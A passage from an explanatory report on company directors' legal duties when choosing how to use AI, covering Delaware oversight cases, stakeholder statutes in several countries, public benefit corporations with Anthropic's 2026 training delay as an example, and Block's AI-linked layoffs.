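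Under Option A, the AI system would handle personal data, decide who gets a refund and tell customers what their contracts mean. The board would need a way to learn whether the system broke privacy, discrimination or consumer law, and would have to respond to clear warnings. Petrin suggests that boards should use lawsuits brought by people outside the company as a guide. In 2024, for example, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. After rulings like this, directors can hardly claim they were unaware of the risk. But one wrong answer about a fare would not make them liable. A shareholder would need evidence that they had ignored violations of the law or warnings of serious harm to the company.

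The oversight duty does not tell the board what to use AI for. Peregrine's *Board Oversight Of AI-Driven Workforce Displacement* finds no express legal obligation on American boards to consider the jobs that AI replaces, beyond the effect on the company's finances and strategy. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give notice of mass layoffs. The National Association of Corporate Directors, a membership body, recommends using technology to support workers rather than replace them, but a board can ignore that recommendation without breaking the law.

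A recent Boeing case shows how much a record of careful monitoring protects directors. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the board for poor oversight, and the settlement paid the company $237.5 million and required it to set up a board committee on aerospace safety. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing aircraft in flight, and three public pension funds sued twenty-five current and former directors and officers.

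Zurn (2026) dismissed the new case in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least twenty-three times in about two and a half years. The pension funds argued that the many reports of defective parts, missing tools and inexperienced staff were warnings that the directors had ignored. Zurn replied that accepting this argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Most of the reports also described what managers were doing about the problems, and many had nothing to do with the door plug. She wrote that Delaware law does not hold directors liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

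The funds also attacked Boeing's production targets, which they said the company could not meet safely. Nelles, Traps and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that Zurn found the board's willingness to delay or change the targets supported the presumption of good faith. They are partners at the law firm that defended Boeing and the directors, so they naturally stress the limits of the duty. But Debevoise, in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), also reads the ruling as reassuring for companies that set ambitious targets and monitor them rigorously. The same reasoning would apply to a target of cutting support costs by 40 per cent with AI. Directors would risk liability if they learned that managers could meet the target only by breaking the law, and kept it anyway.

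Oversight claims can still survive a motion to dismiss, mostly where a board neglected the law. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery allowed most of a claim that former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent had failed to maintain systems for complying with drug regulation (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). In 2026 it let claims proceed against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings over their response to reports of sexual misconduct (Akin, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures*, 2026).

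### Cases that come close to AI

As of mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* also reports no final Delaware decision on failures of AI governance. Any account of what *Caremark* requires of boards that use AI, including the account of Option A above, is therefore an inference from cases about companies that made ice cream, medicines and aircraft.

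A shareholder of T-Mobile US claimed that the company's German parent, Deutsche Telekom, had pressed the board to pool customers' data for the parent's own AI and machine-learning projects. This allegedly made the data easier to steal, and hackers stole it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in May 2024, as Morris James' *Chancery Holds Plaintiff Fails to Meet Rule 23.1 Pleading Standard* explains. The judge, Sam Glasscock, wrote that the shareholder had merely shown that both companies "centralized data to make it easier to access", according to Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile Beats Investor’s Data Aggregation Lawsuit in Delaware* (2024). The shareholder had also failed to explain why a parent that owned most of T-Mobile would want to harm it. The judge ruled on what the shareholder had pleaded, so the decision gives little guidance on how a board should supervise an AI system.

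Delaware judges have been more willing to act on lies about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports a ruling that someone who attracts investment by falsely presenting an AI system as a working product can be liable for fraud. Investors can bring such a claim because someone deceived them, regardless of what the board monitored.

### Can a board breach its duty by refusing AI?

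Some lawyers now suggest that directors could be liable for using too little AI. Petrin applies this argument mainly to directors' own work. Directors must inform themselves, and the standard of care changes with commercial practice. Once most boards use a tool that clearly gives better results, a board without it may fall short of that standard. Petrin thinks this could happen first in risk management and compliance, where AI is already common.

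This argument about how directors should read their papers is plausible, but reliance on AI also needs a limit. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), an Australian judge accepted that AI may help directors cope with long board papers, but warned against using its summaries as a substitute for careful reading, and held that judgement stays with the directors. Delaware directors may rely in good faith on certain experts and officers, but Petrin points out that this protection does not extend to AI tools. A board that chose between A and B by asking a chatbot could therefore look as uninformed as the board of Trans Union.

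The argument is much weaker when applied to what the company does. Suppose the telephone company refuses both options and goes on answering calls as before, while its competitors automate and cut their prices. If the directors considered the options and declined them, they made a business decision, and the presumption protects it. It did not help Shlensky that the nineteen other baseball teams played home games at night. A shareholder would also have to show that automation would have produced a net gain for this company, which Shlensky never showed for floodlights.

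A board that had never discussed AI would be more exposed to liability, because the business judgment rule protects decisions, including a decision to do nothing, but not neglect. The shareholder would still have to prove gross negligence, and the charter would probably waive the damages. The oversight duty would not help the shareholder much either, since losing customers to a cheaper competitor is a business risk and breaks no law. At most, then, directors have a duty to consider AI seriously, and a company that refuses it without good reason faces a greater risk from competitors than from lawsuits.

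### Who can bring a case

Lawsuits over the British duty to promote the company's success, or over similar duties in other common-law countries, are extremely rare. In Britain a shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim, and judges mainly ask whether the directors honestly believed they were acting in the company's interests. They apply a more objective test only in unusual cases, such as when a director never considered the company's interests or hid important information from the board. A claim would have a real chance of success if the director in charge of technology knew that a trial of Option A had gone badly and kept the results from colleagues who then approved it.

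In 2023 the English High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental group that owned shares in Shell, sue the oil company's directors over their climate strategy. The court said that weighing competing considerations was a commercial decision for the directors, which judges were badly placed to make. A court would very probably treat directors' choice between call-centre staff and software the same way.

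Employees generally cannot sue for breach of a director's duty, even where a statute names them among the people whose interests directors should consider. They could buy shares and apply to bring a claim as shareholders, but they would then have to argue that the decision harmed the company, and the company would receive any money. In South Africa, however, trade unions and employees' representatives can start a derivative claim, and Canadian federal law lets a judge allow any "proper person" to bring one. Elsewhere, employees have to rely on their contracts and on employment law. In Britain, replacing a worker with AI is not in itself unfair dismissal, as long as the company follows a fair procedure.

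British directors can easily protect themselves. If the minutes record that the board considered the employees before making its choice, even briefly, a court is unlikely to give permission for a challenge on the employees' behalf to proceed.

### New limits in Delaware and Texas

In March 2025 Delaware adopted SB 21, a law that mainly concerns conflicts of interest. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), it is widely seen as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of moving to other states. If the telephone company had a controlling shareholder that also owned the firm selling the software for Option A, that shareholder would be on both sides of the deal. Previously, the business judgment rule protected such a deal only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders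 approved it. As Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains, either approval is now enough, except when the controlling shareholder is taking the company private.

In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB21, including its application to most earlier deals, in a shareholder's suit over Clearway Energy's $117 million purchase from its controlling shareholder. The law now protects directors, officers and controlling shareholders from both damages and court orders if a deal has the right approval, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

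These rules make no difference to a board that has no conflict and is choosing between A and B, but another part of SB 21 might. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) notes that the law restricts shareholders' demands for company records. Shareholders who cannot see emails and working papers will find it harder to show that a forecast was dishonest or that directors ignored a warning about an AI system.

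Texas went further in 2025 with SB 29, which wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. According to the law firm Sidley, the law also lets listed companies, and others with more than 500 shareholders that opt in, require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, alone or together, before they bring a derivative suit. The company can set that minimum as high as 3 per cent of the shares, which would have prevented Shlensky from suing with his two shares in the Cubs.

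The first test of the threshold involved Southwest Airlines. According to A&O Shearman's *Texas Court Upholds First SB 29 Shareholding Threshold Bylaw*, an activist fund bought 11 per cent of the airline in 2024 and criticised its board for not making commercial changes that were normal elsewhere in the industry. Southwest then dropped its long-standing policy of carrying bags free. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 shares, complained to the board. Southwest then adopted the 3 per cent threshold, and Gusinsky later sued.

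A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) puts the share count at about 491 million, so Gusinsky would have needed nearly 15 million shares to sue. He argued that he had complained before the threshold existed, but the judge held that a lawsuit starts only when it is filed. Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* adds that accusing the directors of breaching their duties did not exempt him from the threshold either. The activist fund could easily have met the threshold, but it had no need to sue because the board had already made the kind of change the fund wanted.

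## Laws that tell directors to consider other interests

In Delaware, directors may look after employees only as a way of helping shareholders, though judges rarely check. Legislators elsewhere have rewritten the duty itself. In *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, Ahern (2026) sorts the common-law versions into four models of what a company is for and asks how much room each gives a board to consider employees when it adopts AI. One is shareholder primacy. Enlightened shareholder value keeps shareholders' benefit as the goal but requires directors to consider other people's interests while pursuing it. Stakeholder-friendly laws allow directors to give those interests some weight, and stakeholder-value laws make them part of the goal.

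| Model | Example | Jobs lost to AI | Who can sue the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | Delaware | The board may weigh them if that helps shareholders | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf |
| Enlightened shareholder value | UK, section 172 | The board must consider them, but shareholders' benefit decides | The company, or a shareholder with a judge's permission |
| Stakeholder friendly | Canada, section 122(1.1); New Zealand, section 131(5) | The board may weigh them | The company, or a shareholder or director with a judge's permission; in Canada also any other "proper person" |
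| Stakeholder value | India, section 166 | The board must act in employees' interests as well as shareholders' | The company or its shareholders; officials can also prosecute |

Statutes don't always fit a single category. Section 224 of Ireland's Companies Act 2014 requires directors to consider the interests of employees in general, even though Ireland is usually classed as a shareholder primacy country.

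### Britain

Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they honestly consider "most likely to promote the success of the company" for the benefit of its members. In doing so, they must have regard to matters including employees' interests, long-term consequences, customers, suppliers, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. The experts who reviewed company law before the Act considered a "pluralist" duty, which would have given equal weight to the interests of employees and shareholders. They rejected it, partly because nobody could have held directors to account for how they balanced the two.

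Suppose the telephone company is British. A director would breach section 172 by voting for Option A, which replaces most of the support staff with AI, without asking how many people will lose their jobs. Once the director has asked and learned that the number is 250, voting for A because it earns more complies with the section. If A and B were worth about the same to shareholders, the director could choose B for the staff's sake and say so. But the section does not permit a director to choose B while believing that shareholders would do better under A.

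Suits are rare, partly because a judge must refuse a shareholder permission to continue a claim if a director following section 172 would not pursue it. Since 2019, regulations have required large companies to publish an annual statement of how their directors considered the listed matters. Unions and journalists can quote the statement, but employees cannot sue over it.

British law lets directors give employees more than they are owed when a business closes. In 1960 the company that owned the *News Chronicle* and the *Star* sold both newspapers, and its board wanted to share the proceeds among the staff who had lost their jobs. A shareholder sued, and in *Parke v Daily News* (1962) the High Court stopped the payments because they were for the employees' benefit and not the company's. Parliament later reversed this result. Under section 247 of the 2006 Act, a company can provide for its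 employees when it closes or transfers all or part of its business, even if this does nothing for the company's success. Shareholders have to approve, unless the company's constitution leaves the decision to the board. The telephone company could use this power to pay its call-centre staff more than their contracts require, though a shareholder might argue that the company has not closed that part of its business, because its software still answers the phones.

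### Canada and New Zealand

The leading Canadian case is *BCE Inc v 1976 Debentureholders* (2008). In 2007 the board of BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, accepted a buyout at C$42.75 a share, about 40 per cent above the market price. Bell Canada was to guarantee about C$30 billion of debt for the deal. Its existing bonds lost about a fifth of their value, and the bondholders sued. The Supreme Court of Canada sided with the board, but held that directors owe their duty to the corporation and that shareholders' interests do not come first, even when a company is for sale. Where interests conflict, directors must use their judgement and treat the people affected fairly.

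Canada's Parliament wrote part of this into the federal company statute in 2019. Section 122(1.1) says directors "may consider" the interests of shareholders, employees, pensioners, creditors, consumers and governments, as well as the environment and the corporation's long-term interests. Unlike a Delaware board that had decided on a cash sale, a Canadian board could therefore accept a $50 bid that saved the call centres over a $51 bid that did not, if it honestly thought the lower bid was better for the corporation.

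Still, the bondholders in *BCE* lost. The directors had considered their interests and decided only to honour their contracts, and a board could treat its call-centre staff the same way. Canadian judges can also use the oppression remedy to compensate people whose reasonable expectations a company has unfairly disregarded. But the remedy protects shareholders, creditors, directors and officers. A dismissed employee might qualify as a creditor if owed wages, but probably not if the company had paid everything due under the contract.

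New Zealand added a similar permission in August 2023. Under section 131(5) of its Companies Act, directors deciding what is best for the company may consider matters other than maximising profit, such as environmental and social ones. The National Party opposed the change and was leading the government by the end of that year, which left the provision's future uncertain. Repeal would probably make little difference, because the subsection begins with "To avoid doubt" and its supporters said it clarified what directors could already do.

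### India

Section 166 of India's Companies Act 2013 goes furthest. It requires directors to promote the company's objects for the benefit of its members and in the best interests of the company, its employees, the shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment. An Indian board that chose Option B for its employees' sake would be pursuing a goal the statute names. But Parliament did not rank the goals, so a board that chose Option A could say it had put the shareholders first this time.

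Employees would struggle to challenge that reply. A director who breaches the section faces a fine of between 100,000 and 500,000 rupees, very roughly $1,000 to $6,000, but only a shareholder or an official can start the prosecution. Employees also cannot bring class actions under the Act, as shareholders and depositors can. India's Supreme Court decided in 1983 that workers have a right to be heard when a court considers winding up their company, but replacing a support department with software involves no such hearing. Naniwadekar and Varottil (2016), in *The Stakeholder Approach Towards Directors' Duties Under Indian Company Law*, concluded that the language favouring stakeholders is of little practical use to them.

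### What American directors did with their freedom

More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which, like the Canadian provision, let directors consider the interests of employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and most of the others followed during the hostile takeovers of that decade. Pennsylvania directors need not treat any group's interests as dominant, so they could openly prefer Option B. But the statute creates no duty that employees can enforce, so directors could also openly prefer Option A.

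*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined how directors had used this freedom in more than a hundred deals from the previous two decades, in which companies covered by a constituency statute were sold to private equity firms. Such a sale is a good time to bargain for employees, because the buyer wants the board's support and the staff have reason to worry about their jobs. *The Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2019) found that employment at listed companies fell by 13 per cent over the two years after a buyout, relative to similar firms.

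The directors obtained a premium over the market price for shareholders. They also negotiated gains for executives and themselves, such as payments and continued positions. They very rarely obtained limits on the buyer's freedom to dismiss employees. When an agreement did protect employees, the buyer usually promised to keep pay or benefits at a similar level for a short period, and employees generally had no right to enforce the promise. After considering several explanations, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita concluded that directors have little incentive to protect anyone except shareholders, so permission to protect others does not change how they act.

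The sample may make directors look worse than they are. A board that cared a lot about its employees might have refused to sell to private equity, so its company would not be in the sample. Directors who are selling their company also have less commercial reason to please employees than directors who will need them next year. But most of these statutes were meant for takeovers. If directors did not use their freedom to consider other interests in a takeover, there is little reason to expect them to use it when deciding whether to replace support staff with software.

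A supporter of stronger laws could accept all of this and attribute it to the word "may". The study covers laws that permit directors to consider other interests but don't let anyone enforce this, so it offers little evidence of what directors would do under a duty that employees could enforce in court. None of the countries above has quite tried that, although Canadian employees can ask a judge to accept them as "proper persons" to bring a claim.

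### Public benefit corporations

An American company can instead change its directors' duty by registering as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that Delaware has allowed since 2013. Under section 362 of the state's company statute, such a company names a public benefit in its charter. Section 365 requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

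This would change the telephone company's sums. Over five years Option A was worth $15.9 million to the company and Option B $8.0 million, but A also cost dismissed workers and callers about $15 million between them. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to count that loss, but the statute does not tell them how much. If they value a dollar lost by workers and callers at *w* dollars of shareholders' money, A is better when

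15.9 − 15*w* > 8.0

or when *w* is below about 0.53. A board that valued other people's losses at half the rate of shareholders' gains would choose A, and one that valued them at 60 cents in the dollar would choose B. Both would have balanced.

Section 365 protects both boards. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Under section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, so the call-centre staff could not sue unless they owned enough stock. Those suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

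A company can also drop its public benefit status fairly easily. Doing so originally required the votes of two-thirds of the shares. Since 2020, once the board has proposed the change, a simple majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires more.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, announced that it had delayed training its next model. Eleven days earlier it had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the listing was set to make it the most valuable company with that status, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

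Anthropic told investors about the balancing duty before it sold them shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it lists its shares, sets out the duty on the cover page and names the public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In the final prospectus, Anthropic added that directors' responsibilities to others might conflict with shareholders' financial interests and affect the value of the shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft, apparently the same delay it announced more prominently after the sale.

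The filing also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove certain directors, who together will form a majority of the board. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the Trust fills only three of the seven seats by itself. Other shareholders fill three more, and the founders control 50.1 per cent of that vote. The Trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement.

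The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as writing that the company wanted better alignment, meaning a model that behaves more reliably as people intend. He also wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. No security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

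An ordinary Delaware corporation could lawfully have done the same, because its board could easily defend the delay as good for shareholders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth. Delaying it for six weeks would then cost about $0.8 billion in sales, and less in profit. The company was worth about $1.42 trillion at the end of 30 November, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). If the theft of its best model would destroy 5 per cent of that value, or $71 billion, the delay would be worth its cost if it made theft just over one percentage point less likely. If losing ground to competitors made the delay ten times as expensive, it would have to make theft about 11 points less likely. The assumptions about added revenue, theft losses and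 competition are invented, but an informed board could honestly hold them, and under the business judgment rule no judge would substitute different ones.

The share price would not have helped a shareholder who wanted to sue, either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent at the opening that morning, and they closed nearly 16 per cent up. Investors may have liked the decision, but 정 also mentions bargain hunters, because the shares had fallen below their issue price the week before. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4 per cent the same day.

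A company without public benefit status would have had to explain itself more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. A court struck down craigslist's rights plan partly because the directors defended it as a way to protect the company's culture rather than its value. Amodei also says that responsible practices attract good employees and sometimes customers. That reason would satisfy Delaware's ordinary standard of conduct, and an ordinary company would have had to rely on it alone.

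Public benefit status would matter more if somebody tried to buy Anthropic. Ortutay quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the effect on the public against the price. The founders' votes may be an even better defence for Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes the company's warning that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. Founders with that much control could also protect a decision to delay for safety at a company with no public benefit in its charter.

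The status also gives outsiders no way to demand a delay. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it acknowledged that being a public benefit corporation gives directors legal latitude but does not make them accountable to other stakeholders. If the company had trained the model on schedule with weak security, a shareholder would have needed about 18,800 shares, at the closing price of $106.45, to sue the board for failing to balance competing interests. The shareholder would then have had to overcome the protection that section 365 gives directors. The trustees could remove the directors they had elected, but as Gadinis points out, they cannot make everyday decisions for the company.

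The six-week delay cost little enough that shareholders' interests and the public's were still aligned. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar whom Ortutay also quotes, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the company would keep the power to pause a release after missing a revenue target. If the delay lasted a year while competitors took Anthropic's customers, the directors of an ordinary company could continue it only if they believed it would eventually pay off financially. Anthropic's directors could lawfully continue it even if they admitted that it never would, for as long as the founders and the Trust left them in office.

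## How pay, share prices and investors press managers toward profit

Anthropic's founders and trustees can keep its directors in office even if a delay is expensive. At most listed companies, directors need the votes of outside shareholders, executives receive much of their pay in shares, and anyone who thinks the business could earn more can try to buy it. If these pressures are strong enough, a board will choose the more profitable use of AI even though no court would require it to.

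### What puts pressure on a chief executive

Share-based pay is the most direct pressure. It makes up most of what large American companies pay their chief executives, and its value depends on the share price, which reflects the profits investors expect. Suppose the telephone company's chief executive holds shares and share awards worth 0.5 per cent of the company. On the finance department's five-year figures, replacing most of the support staff (Option A) is worth $7.9 million more than giving them AI tools (Option B), so choosing A would make the chief executive about $40,000 richer, a small sum for someone who earns millions.

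But suppose investors expect A's extra $9 million a year to last, and value the company at 15 times its yearly profit. Ignoring tax, A then raises the company's market value by $107 million more than B does ($135 million less the extra $28 million A costs up front). The chief executive's share of that difference is about $535,000. The incentive therefore depends heavily on how long investors think the savings will last, and the chief executive may privately disagree with them.

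Bonuses can distort the choice further. Many companies base them on an adjusted profit that leaves out one-off costs such as severance. If the telephone company leaves out all the up-front costs, A adds $14 million to the first year's adjusted profit and B adds $5 million. A manager with such a bonus would prefer A even if the software needed replacing after three years and A lost the company $3.9 million as a result.

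The timing of share awards also seems to affect investment. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that spending on research and equipment grew more slowly when more of a chief executive's shares were about to vest, or become free to sell. Boards had mostly set the vesting dates years earlier, so a sudden shortage of good projects probably doesn't explain the slowdown. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed more than 400 financial executives, and about 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Such pressure could lead a manager to announce Option A early but skimp on testing the software, or to put off the whole project because of its up-front cost.

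Boards also dismiss chief executives after poor results, and they don't separate bad management from bad luck very well. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. When an industry's performance fell from among the best to among the worst, companies in it became roughly twice as likely to force out their chief executives. The chief executive of a telephone company can't prevent an industry slump, but can avoid being the only one who hasn't replaced call centres with AI when it comes. Fear of dismissal probably pushes managers to copy their competitors' uses of AI, even if other uses would be more profitable.

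A takeover becomes attractive when a bidder thinks it could earn much more from a company than the share price implies, because bidders usually have to pay well above the market price. If the telephone company is worth $1 billion and the premium is 30 per cent, a bidder needs to find $300 million of extra value, the equivalent of about 38 decisions as lucrative as choosing A over B. Keeping one call centre open out of kindness would not be enough to attract a bid. Managers who fear a bid therefore have to look for savings across the whole business.

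*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) compared factories before and after American states passed laws that made takeovers harder. Managers protected by these laws paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff, and closed fewer old plants. They also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. Karpoff and Wittry (2018) later showed that results from these laws can change once researchers account for court rulings and the defences that companies already had, so the sizes of the effects are doubtful. The wage finding still fits the idea that many managers would treat their staff more generously if it were safe to do so.

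Activist funds apply similar pressure without buying the whole company. A fund buys a stake, publishes a list of changes and threatens to nominate its own board candidates. Something like this happened at Southwest before it dropped free bags. Managers often settle before a vote. *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Brav, Jiang and Kim, 2015) followed the factories of companies that activist hedge funds had targeted. Productivity rose over the next three years, but employees' wages and hours stagnated. A fund that thought the telephone company was slow to automate could ask specifically for Option A.

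The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders require for their money. If they doubt a company's prospects, the company has to pay more interest or sell new shares at a lower price, and managers respond by demanding a higher return from each project. This can work against automation. Option A costs more up front, so Option B is worth more once the required return passes about 18 per cent a year. The pressure is much stronger on a company that has to keep raising billions to build AI than on an established telephone company that pays for its projects out of profits.

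### Block cuts 4,000 jobs

Block, an American financial technology company, owns Square, which handles payments for shops, and Cash App, a consumer app for payments and loans. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that Block would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. He gave AI as the reason, writing that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building could "do more and do it better", and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

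The same letter reported that quarterly gross profit, which is revenue less the direct costs of providing the services, had risen 24 per cent from a year earlier. Block raised its forecast for 2026 gross profit to $12.20 billion. Its November forecast had been $11.98 billion, according to CoinMarketCap's *Jack Dorsey's Block Cutting 10% of Staff in Third Layoff Since 2024*. Block also expected adjusted operating income, a profit measure that excludes restructuring costs and some other items, to grow 54 per cent to $3.20 billion.

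Block's shares had closed at $54.53 just before the announcement. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, reported that they reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading, a rise of about 26 per cent. Saini (2026), in *Jack Dorsey's Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands*, put the rise at 22 per cent and wrote that investors had been rewarding companies that could show savings from AI.

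Dorsey later described how he and his colleagues had chosen the number, in a podcast quoted in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026). Over the Christmas holidays they had tried the newest AI models and found them much more capable. They then asked how few people Block would need to keep its service running, how few to satisfy its regulators, and how few to rebuild itself around AI and grow enough to meet "our commitments we've made to the Street", meaning its forecasts to investors. The process took about three weeks. Dorsey sent the board a detailed note, and the directors were receptive.

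The forecasts to investors thus helped determine how many people kept their jobs. But investors probably did not force Dorsey to make the cuts. Block's gross profit was already growing faster than the company had promised. Dorsey and his co-founder, Jim McKelvey, hold much of a class of shares with ten votes each, which makes a hostile takeover or a dismissal very difficult. Dorsey has also taken a token salary for years, though he owns so many shares that he gains a great deal when the price rises. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 as its stock lagged.

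Dorsey's letter does not appeal to a legal duty either. Block had had a good year and could have kept all 10,000 people, and Delaware's business judgment rule would have protected its directors. He wrote that he would rather make the change "honestly and on our own terms" than have to do it later. He seems to have acted on a belief about technology, and doing so was also very well rewarded.

### Why the cuts do not explain the whole rise

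Economists measure reactions to news with an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved on an ordinary day, given what the market did, and subtract this from the actual movement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share price's usual drift and β is how strongly the price follows the market. The result measures the combined effect of all the day's news about the company, so when a company announces its financial results, a new forecast and 4,000 job cuts in one document, the method cannot separate their effects on the share price.

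The size of the savings helps a little to explain the rise in Block's share price. In November 2026 Block projected that February's job cuts would save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which cites Business Insider. The midpoint is roughly $640 million after tax at about 25 per cent. Block had about 600 million shares, so the price rise on the night of the announcement added between $7 billion and $9 billion to its market value.

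If the savings last forever and investors discount them at 8 per cent, they are worth about $8 billion. The cuts alone would then explain the whole rise, and the good results and better gross profit forecast would have added nothing. If the savings last only five years, perhaps because competitors make the same cuts and lower their prices, they are worth about $2.5 billion, or roughly a third of the rise. Investors in February had to guess both the size of the savings and how long they would last.

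The profit forecast is ambiguous in the same way. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, told analysts that it reflected both business growth and a smaller cost base, and that most of the benefit from the cuts would come in the second half of the year. The forecast implied that gross profit would rise by $1.84 billion from 2025 and adjusted operating income by $1.12 billion. Block therefore expected its adjusted operating expenses to rise by about $700 million even after it cut two-fifths of its staff, partly because it planned more lending and marketing.

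Some of the news was already public. Fortune (2026) had reported on 7 February that up to a tenth of Block's staff might lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. An investor who already expected 1,000 job cuts would have been reacting only to the other 3,000. The shares had also risen 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, before it came out.

### Was AI the reason?

The rise is also weak evidence about AI, because investors may have been pleased to see Block shed staff it had never needed. Block employed about 13,000 people in late 2023 and had already cut around 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 more in March 2025. Payment Expert (2026) reported that, the day after the announcement, Dorsey admitted the company had over-hired during the pandemic because it built separate structures for Square and Cash App. But he said the over-hiring explanation left out how much more complicated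 the business had become since it moved into lending and banking.

In reply, Ahuja cited Block's gross profit per employee in an interview for *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). It had stayed at around $500,000 while the company was hiring quickly, then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and was expected to reach about $2 million in 2026. But most of that last increase comes from having fewer employees. If Block earned its forecast $12.20 billion with 10,000 employees, the figure would be about $1.2 million. Dismissing 4,000 people would raise it by the same amount whether software had replaced them or they had had nothing to do.

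Her better evidence was about particular tasks. A model for judging loan risk had taken a full quarter to build, but took a fraction of that time with AI tools. Finished code per engineer rose by more than 40 per cent between September and February. These gains came before the cuts, so Block had some reason to think smaller teams could manage. But the gains were in engineering, and are little evidence of how many people Block needed in other departments.

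### Block after February

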